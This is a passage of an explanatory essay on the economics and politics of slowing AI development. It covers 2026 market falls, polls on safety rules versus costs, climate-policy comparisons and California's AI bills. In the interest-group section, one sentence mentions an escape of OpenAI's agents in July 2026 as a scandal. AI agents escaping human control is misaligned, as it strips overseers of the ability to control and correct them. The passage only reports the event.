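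The market as a whole hardly moved. The S&P 500 fell 0.5%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026), and rising oil prices and expectations of higher interest rates also pushed shares down that day. A week later, chipmakers led a rally that took the broader, technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite to a record close, as STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026) reported.

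Investors may have recovered so quickly because they didn't believe a slowdown would happen. Luria himself said the companies weren't slowing down unless they announced a halt to training. Others thought a slowdown wouldn't hurt. In *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026), Billy Leung of Global X Management said slower progress would help companies make money from what they had already built. A law requiring a slowdown could have a much larger effect than the essay did.

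### The market falls of autumn 2026

Much larger falls followed in November. The last column of this table applies each day's percentage fall to a $60,000 balance in an S&P 500 fund.

| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Loss on $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 14 | −0.5% | −0.6% | $300 |
| November 5 | −4.4% | −5.5% | $2,640 |
| November 20 | −3.7% | −5.3% | $2,220 |
| December 4 | −1.5% | −2.4% | $880 |

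In late October, Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever after its advertising and search revenue fell short of expectations, and Meta's and Amazon's shares slumped too. By November 2, the Nasdaq 100 was more than 10% below its October 6 peak, which investors call a correction. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026) attributed the decline to worries about how much companies were spending on AI and when the spending would pay off.

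Politics played a larger part when AI-related stocks fell on November 5, after Democrats won the midterm elections. Investors feared that the new Congress would restrict data centers and slow AI development, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026). The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia fell 17.3% and 9.3%, and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, fell 7.5%. Congress had not passed any such restrictions, but this is the closest example so far of how markets might react to a slowdown imposed by law. Praveen Agrawal of OakNorth, a bank, expected data centers already under construction to keep AI on track through 2028, and saw more risk for later projects.

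The causes of the fall in technology shares on November 20 were harder to separate. Analysts cited a possible slowdown in data-center construction, tighter rules on exporting chips and doubts that AI companies could keep spending without limit. A scandal involving Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had also hurt the company's shares. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) reports that most shares outside technology rose that day, including those of the homebuilder Lennar. This is consistent with investors expecting other industries to do well without the AI boom, but one day of trading is weak evidence.

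The Business Times also blames November's falls partly on circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers pay for one another's purchases. On December 4, a weak jobs report and doubts about OpenAI's revenue pushed shares down again, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Closing Report* (2026).

The autumn looked more like the start of a bust than the effect of a slowdown. Shares in the big companies that buy chips mostly held up in September, but Krugman later put them 27% below their peak. If investors had feared only a slowdown that would save these companies money, the shares should have done better.

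Not everyone with a retirement account will have felt poorer. On December 4, the S&P 500 was about 6% below its September 21 level but up nearly 7% since the start of the year. If the couple had started the year with $60,000 in their account, they would have gained almost $4,000. They might have seen a gain or a loss, depending on when they last checked the balance.

### Whether opinion moved with the market

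If immediate losses turn people against a slowdown, support should have fallen when share prices fell, at least among people who blamed the losses on calls to slow AI. Nobody seems to have tested this. In September, before the big falls, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In the same poll, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). By early December, no published poll appeared to have repeated these questions.

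A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken around the time of the elections found that 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and 73% thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society. Many people still distrusted AI after the market began to fall in October. But the poll can't show whether support for a slowdown had risen or fallen, because people can fear for their jobs and also want their pension funds to recover.

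The elections don't settle the question either. Voters gave Democrats a sweeping victory the day after the Nasdaq 100 entered its correction, even though several prominent Democrats wanted to restrain AI. But voters were also deciding on many other issues, and the largest one-day fall came after the election.

Even a well-timed poll would be hard to interpret. Someone who lost $2,640 on November 5 could blame politicians for threatening to slow AI. They could also blame AI companies for borrowing too much and decide that the industry needed stricter rules.

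## How support changes when a cost is named

Most polls about the speed of AI ask people whether they want it to slow down without mentioning what they would give up. Some pollsters add that new rules might hold back innovation or let China take the lead. Warnings about innovation barely reduce support, while the prospect of the United States giving up control over AI reduces it a lot. No pollster seems to have told people what a slowdown would cost them in dollars.

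### When nobody mentions a cost

In September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, Labow reports. Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. YouGov had found almost the same split in July, with 63% saying too quickly, 24% about right and 2% too slowly, so Amodei's September essay probably didn't create this opinion.

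In a Quinnipiac University poll published at the end of September, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% wanted them to keep the current pace and 5% wanted them to speed up, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In total, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, more than the 64% who called the pace too fast. One likely reason is that the question mentioned an advantage of slowing down, time to check that AI is safe, but no disadvantage.

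People also want things that a slowdown might threaten. Most adults in the poll covered by the Los Angeles Times said growing the economy should be a very important part of the government's approach to AI, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could support both slower AI and faster growth.

### When the cost is slower progress

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that when Gallup asked US adults to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% weren't sure. The rules were favored by 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates the question to September 2025. The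 summary of a June 2026 survey, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), gives no updated figure, but it reports that people have become less optimistic about what AI will do for the economy, productivity and jobs.

The margin was even wider a year later in the Quinnipiac University Poll, where 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% opposed it.

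Slower development is a drawback only to people who like the current speed, so these results are weaker evidence than they look that people will give something up for safety. If residents of a street where cars drive too fast were asked whether they would accept a lower speed limit even if it slowed traffic, most would say yes, because they want slower traffic.

The question is a better test of people who are happy with AI's pace. If about 64% of the public thinks AI is developing too fast and 86% would accept standards that slow it down, at least 22% would accept them without thinking AI is too fast. That is more than half of the remaining 36%. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different polls, but it suggests that many people would accept slower development even though they don't object to the current pace.

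Respondents may not have thought about what faster AI development would bring, though. "Slower AI development" could mean waiting longer for a better chatbot or for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept safety rules that delayed such a treatment by two years, which would test much more directly whether people value forgone benefits.

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, tried harder to make people face tradeoffs. Between January 29 and February 4, 2026, it asked 2,036 people to rate the importance of 20 principles for a good future with AI. It then added costs to the principles, asking, for example, about verifying that AI is trustworthy "even if it slows innovation". Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that support "barely moved" from the versions with no cost. With the costs included, 86% still considered verification important,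 and 87% considered it important to hold companies accountable even if this exposed them to lawsuits.

Rating a principle as important commits people to little, however, since they can rate all 20 highly. Fathom found that child safety was the most popular principle, with 90% calling it very important. But when Fathom asked people to choose, on child safety, between checking products before launch and letting companies release them faster with continued monitoring, the public was split.

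Continued monitoring is also a safety measure, and some people may think it works better than a single check before launch, so the split doesn't necessarily mean half the public would trade children's safety for speed. Supporters of a slowdown could likewise lose people who care about safety whenever opponents offer a faster policy that also sounds safe.

### When the cost is losing to China

Politicians who oppose a slowdown talk much more about China than about innovation. Their argument about China seems to have surprisingly little effect on whether Americans want safety rules at home.

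In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. The wording probably raised that share, because few people like to oppose being careful, and a company could be careful without being slow.

In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters a tougher question, whether they would want stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority would. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more of them wanted the rules than opposed them. A year earlier, the firm had found a similar majority for rules that might make American companies less competitive.

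Americans still care about leading in AI. El Balad reports that in the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety above staying ahead in the innovation race, but 69% said it was important to keep competing with China. CBS News found in the same month that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The country could do both only if China slowed down too, which would probably require an international agreement.

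Support weakens most when slowing AI would require an international agreement. In the Fathom survey, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) until its risks were better understood. Only 47% supported international cooperation, and this fell to 34% if the United States had to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*.

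| What people heard | Support |
|---|---|
| Slow AGI until its risks are better understood | 83% |
| Cooperate with other countries on AGI | 47% |
| Cooperate, though the United States gives up some control | 34% |

Most of the decline happened before anyone mentioned giving up control, so the idea of working with other countries was enough to put many people off. Some may have expected China to cheat, and others may have been unsure how such an agreement would work. When Fathom asked people to choose between international coordination and full American control, coordination won by only 49% to 41%, and Republicans preferred control.

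Public support is weakest for an internationally coordinated slowdown, which advocates say they eventually need. The employees who signed the July letter asked for an international effort, and Amodei's plan ends with governments coordinating with China. Support is stronger for a slowdown by one country, but advocates say competition makes that very hard to sustain.

### Hearing both sides first

People who answer an ordinary poll may never have thought about the question before. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation therefore gives people a briefing and the main arguments before asking their opinion. It surveyed 1,202 adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025, and published the full questionnaire in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*.

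Participants first read that AI could create life-saving drugs, find tumors earlier than doctors can, reduce road deaths and add several trillion dollars to the world economy. They then read about the risks, from biased decisions to AI that humans can't control. So everyone had just read about the benefits that a slowdown might delay.

The proposal covered AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government, or an independent tester it had approved, would have to test each new program before it went into general use. A program that failed would not go on the market. Participants read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in turn, and rated how convincing each one was.

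| Argument against required testing | Convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69% | 25% |
| Industry can test products faster by itself | 64% | 22% |
| Companies are already liable for harm | 62% | 20% |
| Caution slows AI, raises prices and loses benefits | 60% | 20% |
| Companies have no interest in harming customers | 59% | 19% |

Participants found the arguments in favor more convincing. Between 77% and 84% found each one convincing, and for four of the five, at least 39% found the argument very convincing. At the end, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it.

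If 60% found the argument about prices and lost benefits convincing and 79% favored testing, at least 39% must have done both. These people seem to have accepted that the rules would have a cost and decided the rules were worth it. Opportunity cost neglect can't easily explain their support, because they had read about the cost a few minutes earlier.

We can't tell from the study how many people the argument persuaded, because every participant read it. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a second group that read everything except the cost. In Persson and Tinghög's health care experiment, reminding people of other uses for the money reduced support by 6 to 10 points. If the argument about AI had the same effect, between 85% and 89% of participants would have favored testing if they hadn't read it. Even with a drop of that size, a large majority still favored testing after the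 cost was named.

Participants were more receptive to the idea that officials would abuse their power than to the idea that people would miss out on benefits. An opponent of AI rules might therefore do better by warning about abuse of power than by describing delayed cures. But the cost argument was vague, with no disease named among the "many possible benefits" and no amount given for the costs that companies would pass on.

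People who could least afford higher prices were somewhat less supportive. About 72% of participants with household incomes under $50,000 favored testing, compared with 87% of those with incomes over $150,000. Higher prices might partly explain the gap, but education could too, since support was 93% among people with postgraduate degrees and 75% among those who had not gone beyond high school.

The proposal is also milder than most from 2026. It would delay new products for lenders and employers but wouldn't stop companies from training more capable models. People who approve of testing a loan program might still oppose a pause that delayed medical research.

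### Choosing between whole policies

A law usually combines several features, and a voter may like some of them and dislike others. In a *conjoint experiment*, researchers show people pairs of policies with randomly varied features and ask which one they prefer. From many such choices, they can work out how much each feature raises or lowers support.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, was written by either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

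For example, someone might have to choose between a national safety rule written by technology companies and an international innovation rule written by governments. If they chose the safety rule, it might have been because of its aim or because of who wrote it. One choice can't show which, but each person judged nine pairs, for a total of about 128,000 choices. Safety rules were as likely as innovation rules to come from companies or governments, so the other features balanced out across all the choices.

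People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was about four times as large as the effect of either of the other two features.

The 12-point gap slightly understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, and those choices can't show which aim people prefer. Given the overall split of 56% to 44%, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time when the aims differed. A split of 60% to 40% is still much closer than Gallup's 80% to 9%.

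The difference could arise because the experiment gave people other features to think about, or because its alternative to safety rules was a rule that encourages innovation, while Gallup's was to weaken the rules. Carelessness explains little of the difference. About 39% of people failed a difficult attention test that told them to ignore the apparent question and select two particular answers, but the preference for safety was only slightly stronger among those who passed.

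The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but the result wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.072, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time). It became significant when the researchers didn't adjust the sample to match the population, so it is better read as weak evidence of a small preference than as evidence of no preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology.

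Privileged people also cared less about putting safety first. The researchers compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points smaller in the privileged group. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. These people may expect more of AI's benefits or own more of the stocks that a slowdown would hurt, but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

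Before choosing, participants read about the benefits and risks of AI in the area they were asked about. For the workplace, the benefits included productivity and economic growth. As in the Maryland study, a majority preferred safety after being reminded what AI could offer. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety most strongly. Since perceived risk affects the answers this much, a serious AI accident could change support for a slowdown even if the cost of the slowdown stayed the same.

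The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, but not in medicine, where Americans are most hopeful about it. It also presented safety and innovation as different goals and didn't specify how much growth a safety rule would prevent, so people who chose safety weren't agreeing to accept any particular loss of growth.

### When another option is available

Support for a pause can range from a small minority to a majority, depending on what else people can choose. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between different pairs of policies. One policy set mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models, including guardrails against building biological weapons and evading human control. Another temporarily banned systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The third left AI unregulated, with users responsible for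 anything illegal they did with it.

Respondents preferred the standards to no regulation by 78% to 8% and to the ban by 66% to 21%, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). But they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. So about two-thirds of those who would choose the ban over no regulation seem to want something milder.

Other polls fit this pattern. In October 2025, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025). The institute organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

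| Poll | What people could choose | Share who chose to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Support or oppose a pause | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop, slow down, keep the pace or speed up | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

The polls differ in their dates, samples and wording, so the answer options can't explain every difference in the results. But the two AI Policy Institute figures come from the same people on the same two days. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was standards rather than no regulation, though neither question mentioned a cost.

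The same effect was smaller for data centers. Fifty-seven percent would ban data centers in their area if the only alternative was allowing them with no rules for AI. When the alternative included AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow the data centers. The guardrails included safety standards and job protections such as retraining, but nothing about electricity bills. Some opponents may have cared about jobs or safety all along, while others may have been willing to accept a data center as long as someone was regulating it.

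Most people seem to want companies to meet safety requirements, and would accept a halt if they thought the alternative was no requirements at all. A politician could cite the first two rows of the table to claim that most Americans want a pause, or the last row to claim that few do, but either claim would leave out this preference for requirements. Amodei's November plan, with its testing rules and a wait of 60 to 90 days, is closer to the most popular option in these polls than a pause of unknown length would be.

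### How much to trust the answers

Many organizations that pay for these polls have a position on AI and can choose questions that suit them. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns for tighter control. In 2024, rival polls on California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, had opposite results with different descriptions of the bill.

Sponsorship can't explain the overall pattern. Gallup's partner in its survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to lead in technology, yet 80% of respondents chose safety rules over speed. Polls by Quinnipiac, a university, and Fox News, which has a conservative audience, found similar majorities. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no money from AI companies.

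Wording makes a bigger difference. The AI Policy Institute tried eight ways of asking about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for having standards rather than no regulation. Support tends to be even higher when questions ask people whether they agree with a statement. For example, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. When asked to choose between required and voluntary safety reviews, 65% chose required ones. The two questions cover different policies, but many people also find it easier to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement than to argue with it.

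How pollsters recruit people can also affect the results. Labow's figures come from a panel recruited at random from the population, while the Maryland and AI Policy Institute surveys used people who had signed up to take surveys online. Pollsters can adjust such samples for age or education, but these volunteers may still be unusually comfortable with technology.

A more serious problem is that people may not hold these opinions very firmly. In the Maryland survey, 31% of respondents had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. That share was 46% among independents, who were also the least supportive of testing, at 63%. People who have never considered a policy may change their answer after a month of advertising.

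Even firm opinions may have little effect on how people vote. A voter might want AI to slow down and still vote based on inflation or abortion. Most of these polls measure how many people support a rule but not how much they would give up for it, in money or in other policies they want. A small group that expects to lose a lot, such as patients waiting for a treatment or workers who build data centers, could have more influence than a large majority that mildly approves.

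### Putting a price on it

No published study appears to have asked people how much of their own money they would give up for AI regulation or a slowdown. But *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports how much people said they would pay for AI agents that handle everyday tasks. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for help with medicine and physical health, and $2 for mental health and emotional support.

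These amounts show roughly what people think they would gain from one kind of AI service. They don't show what people would lose in a slowdown, since people could keep using existing services, and the benefits a slowdown might delay, such as a cure for cancer, aren't sold by monthly subscription. Trust in AI affected whether people would pay anything, but had no clear effect on how much. Similarly, in the Politico poll on data centers and electricity bills, much of the fall in support came with the first $5.

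A pollster who wanted to put a price on a slowdown would have to decide how to express it. Take the earlier example, in which a 90-day delay keeps output about 0.25% lower. All of these figures describe the same loss:

| Way of stating the cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Share of national output | 0.25% |
| Value today of all future losses | $2.5 trillion |
| National loss per year | $75 billion |
| Average household's loss per year | $560 |
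| Average household's loss per month | $47 |

People would probably react very differently to a household cost figure than to a national one. Because of scope insensitivity, their responses to the household figure should be more informative. The household figure might also reduce support for slowing AI development more than the national figure would.

A survey question that names a cost could also be misleading. "This policy would cost your household $47 a month" sounds like a new bill, but the household would be missing out on extra income. A fairer wording would be that the average household's income would be $47 a month lower than it would otherwise have been. If researchers gave each version to half of a sample, they could measure how much more people dislike paying than missing out, which is half of what people disagree about on this subject.

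The average of $47 a month would also be wrong for many households. The invented couple from earlier sections expected only a tenth of the average gain, so they would estimate their own loss at less than $5 a month.

### What climate policy can teach

Climate policy is the closest comparison, because it also means giving something up now to reduce a risk that may be decades away. For *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve ran a conjoint experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. They varied an agreement's monthly cost to the average household, along with features such as how many countries took part, how they shared the costs and the penalties for countries that broke their promises.

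In the United States, the monthly cost ranged from $53 to $267, or from 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP at the time. People became less likely to support an agreement as its cost rose, and they reacted similarly in all four countries. Because the researchers assigned the costs at random, they could be confident that the cost itself reduced support. An agreement's design could offset some of this loss, since people preferred agreements that included more countries, shared the costs in a way they considered fair and had a small penalty for breaking the rules.

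The cheapest agreement, at $53 a month, cost slightly more than the $47 in the AI example. A similar experiment on AI could therefore use realistic amounts and would probably still measure an effect. It could also test whether people would accept a higher cost if China joined the slowdown, or if the government compensated workers who lost money.

In 2020, Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout published a study of how people want to spread climate costs over time. Majorities in the same four countries supported constant costs, whether the average was low or high, but few people liked costs that started low and rose. This could weaken support for an AI slowdown, because the forgone benefits would probably start small and grow. But people would notice that growth only if someone told them about it, whereas they can see a carbon tax rising.

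In 2017, Matthew Kotchen and colleagues estimated that the average US household would pay about $177 a year more for energy to have a carbon tax. There is no good reason to expect people to value an AI slowdown equally, but if they did, they would accept the $56 a year that a 90-day delay costs when AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth, and reject the $560 a year it costs when AI adds 1 point. The comparison mainly shows that support could depend on how much people think AI will add to growth.

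Other differences between climate change and AI make it hard to predict how people would react to a slowdown if they were told its cost. A carbon tax causes an immediate loss by raising the price of gasoline, while most of the cost of slowing AI would be forgone benefits. That suggests the same dollar cost would reduce support for an AI slowdown less than it reduces support for a carbon tax. But Americans have argued about climate change for decades, and many have made up their minds. Their views on AI are newer and less tied to a party, so learning the cost might change them more. Slowing AI might also delay a cure, which some people would refuse to trade for any amount of money, and the climate experiments didn't test a cost like that.

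An experiment on AI could include all of these. Each person would choose between two slowdown policies that differed at random in how long they lasted, whether China took part, how much income the household would miss out on, how much its bills would rise and how long a new cancer drug would be delayed. Researchers could then estimate how many dollars on a bill have the same effect on people's choices as $10 of missed income, and how many months of drug delay would outweigh either. They would need to repeat the experiment after AI had produced a major cure, to see whether people then gave more weight to the next one.

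Even a good experiment can overstate what people will accept, since survey respondents don't have to pay for the policies they choose. Voters in Washington State, who usually favor Democrats, rejected a carbon tax by 59% to 41% in 2016 and a carbon fee by 57% to 43% two years later. Opponents of those measures could point to the price of gasoline, but an AI slowdown has no equivalent price, so voters would hear about its cost only if someone worked it out and told them.

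## Who makes the cost of delay visible

The companies that would lose most from a slowdown have the best reason to work out its cost and tell voters about it. They can warn about jobs leaving California or China taking the lead, which people can picture more easily than a small change in national output. But in 2026 some of the same companies were asking for a slowdown, and AI money paid for campaigns on both sides.

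### Who organizes and who pays

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often beats a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost one AI company $1 billion a year. A $50 million campaign that lowered the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points would save the company an expected $100 million a year, so the company would gladly pay for all of it.

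In the earlier 1-point example, a 90-day delay costs American households $75 billion a year, or 75 times as much. But each household loses only $560, and one letter to Congress would hardly change the odds of a delay. A household would also benefit from a successful campaign whether or not it helped, so most would leave the work to others.

Large groups can overcome this problem by offering members something besides lobbying. A charity for people with a rare disease gives them advice and company, and once it has members it can also lobby for them. Patients are therefore more likely than taxpayers to campaign against a delay.

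The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who pays and who gains, and gave each combination a name.

| | A few people gain | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Labor law is interest-group politics, because unions and employers both have a lot at stake and fight hard. Farm subsidies are client politics, because farmers lobby for them and taxpayers barely notice the cost. Social Security is majoritarian politics, because nearly everyone pays in and expects a pension.

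A safety rule for frontier AI looks like a case of entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers bear the burden and everyone gets a little protection. Wilson thought such rules needed a skilled advocate, or "entrepreneur", to rouse the public, often with the help of a scandal. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave supporters of AI rules a similar opportunity.

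If consumers expected the rule to bring higher prices or later cures, its politics would become majoritarian, and its fate would depend more on general opinion. Shareholders are harder to classify. Someone with a small retirement account would have little reason to organize, but wealthy households own most of the shares, and some of them can afford to fund a campaign alone. Opponents of a rule therefore have reason to convince as many people as possible that it will hurt them, while supporters have reason to keep the cost on a few large companies.

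### California's SB 1047

Both sides tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill aimed to prevent harms such as mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The state could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of the industry's best practice, if its model caused serious harm or was about to.

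Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce, concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or leave. Encina acknowledged that the loss was difficult to quantify and instead listed what California had to lose. One industry that includes AI research employed 111,259 people at an average wage of $215,968, and its workers paid about $1.86 billion a year in state income tax.

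That is about $138 for each of California's roughly 13.5 million households, but only if the whole industry disappeared. The category also covers most other research in engineering and the physical and life sciences. If 5% of the jobs left, the state would lose about $93 million a year, or $7 per household.

Supporters said hardly anyone would leave. The bill covered every developer doing business in California, so a company that moved its head office to Texas would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that the idea of an exodus was "complete nonsense". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, pointed out that the leading companies had already made voluntary safety commitments.

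The two sides also disagreed about startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked which expenses counted toward the $100 million threshold, such as researchers' salaries or earlier training runs. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, said the state should help small entrepreneurs and academics rather than big technology companies, according to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). But the threshold was higher than the estimated training cost of any model known at the time. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), opponents misdescribed several provisions, including which developers the bill covered.

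Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and that it did not account for whether a system operated in a risky setting.

### Opposite polls on the same bill

In August 2024, CalChamber publicized a poll in which more voters opposed SB 1047 than supported it. For the poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) told 1,005 likely voters that "small startup companies" could face fines in the tens of millions for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave and take jobs with them. He gave no argument in the bill's favor.

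Fines that large were possible, but not for most startups. The bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. A first fine could have reached $10 million only if the company had spent at least $100 million on that computing power.

Pollsters also told voters, just before asking about the bill, that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. The state has about 18 million jobs, so employment would have to grow by about 60%. Wiener called the poll "over the top" and said it described a bill that nobody was writing. CalChamber replied that the question used language from the bill.

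The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, gave arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The question mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as the worry that the law would most hurt small developers and open-source developers, who publish models that anyone can download and change.

In September, AIPI wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a critic of SB1047 who writes Hyperdimensional. The results are in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

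| Poll | What voters read about the cost | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, August | Startups could pay huge fines, and jobs could leave | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, July | Critics fear that it would hit small developers hardest | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Critics say it could concentrate power and harm open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

Both Rosenblatt and AIPI mentioned harm to small companies. Rosenblatt stated it as a fact about the bill and left out the dangers the bill was meant to reduce, while AIPI attributed it to critics and described those dangers. Mentioning a cost may therefore matter less than whether people also hear about the benefits. Even with Rosenblatt's wording, opponents were not a majority.

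The joint poll is the fairest of the three, though it tested a narrow set of costs. Its main question didn't mention jobs, prices or cures, and gave no dollar figure. Support weakened as the poll went on. When it listed more arguments, voters sided with supporters by 54% to 28%. When it named prominent people and groups on each side and included the critics' warning about startups and innovation, the margin narrowed to 48% to 33%. The poll can't separate the effect of the warning from that of hearing that Pelosi opposed the bill.

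### Rules for a few large companies

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It places its main duties on developers that use a very large amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Smaller companies that use as much computing power have lighter duties.

Legislators narrowed the bill to reduce opposition. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Anthropic supported the bill.

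New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers the same companies as SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). SB 1047 would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. The newer laws gave fewer businesses a reason to organize against them.

There appears to be no official estimate of what companies will spend to comply with either law. For the government's own spending, Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that California's justice department expected to spend about $2 million a year, or 15 cents per household, on an earlier version of SB 53. Planning for a public computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million.

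Companies' compliance costs can only be roughly guessed. If ten developers each hired 20 people at $300,000 a year, together they would spend $60 million a year, or about 45 cents per American household. A developer with only $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1.2% of it, and a larger one would spend a much smaller share. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would not be large for the public.

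California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed commission to oversee frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected the companies to cover most of that through fees and penalties. The commission could also affect tax revenue by changing companies' investment plans, but the office called this uncertain.

Rules about how organizations use AI can cost far more, because they apply to many more organizations. StateScoop reported that California's AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would have cost the University of California's health system more than $40 million at first and $24 million a year afterward. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) put the cost at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years.

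Rinehart got those figures by asking four AI models to estimate compliance costs. In another article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, he called compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and found that AI models predicted much higher costs than officials did. Either officials underestimate the work or the models overestimate it. His figures for AB 1018 are also a poor guide to the cost of SB 53 or RAISE, which don't apply to hospitals or ordinary employers.

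### Cures, growth, China and prices

Complying with a frontier rule costs so little per household that opponents have more to gain from talking about what the rule might delay. In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Joshua Levine writes that in the short run a rule costs whatever it takes to administer, plus the output that companies give up. In the long run, he argues, the loss is the products that never appear. He warns that rules that feel reassuring today "may obstruct a life-saving therapeutic".

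Levine names no such drug and estimates no cost. He is discussing state rules in general and worries most about laws like Colorado's, which requires businesses that build or use AI to look for possible harms in advance. Supporters of SB 53 can reply that publishing a safety plan doesn't delay drug research. That reply wouldn't work for a long pause in training, which could delay some discoveries.

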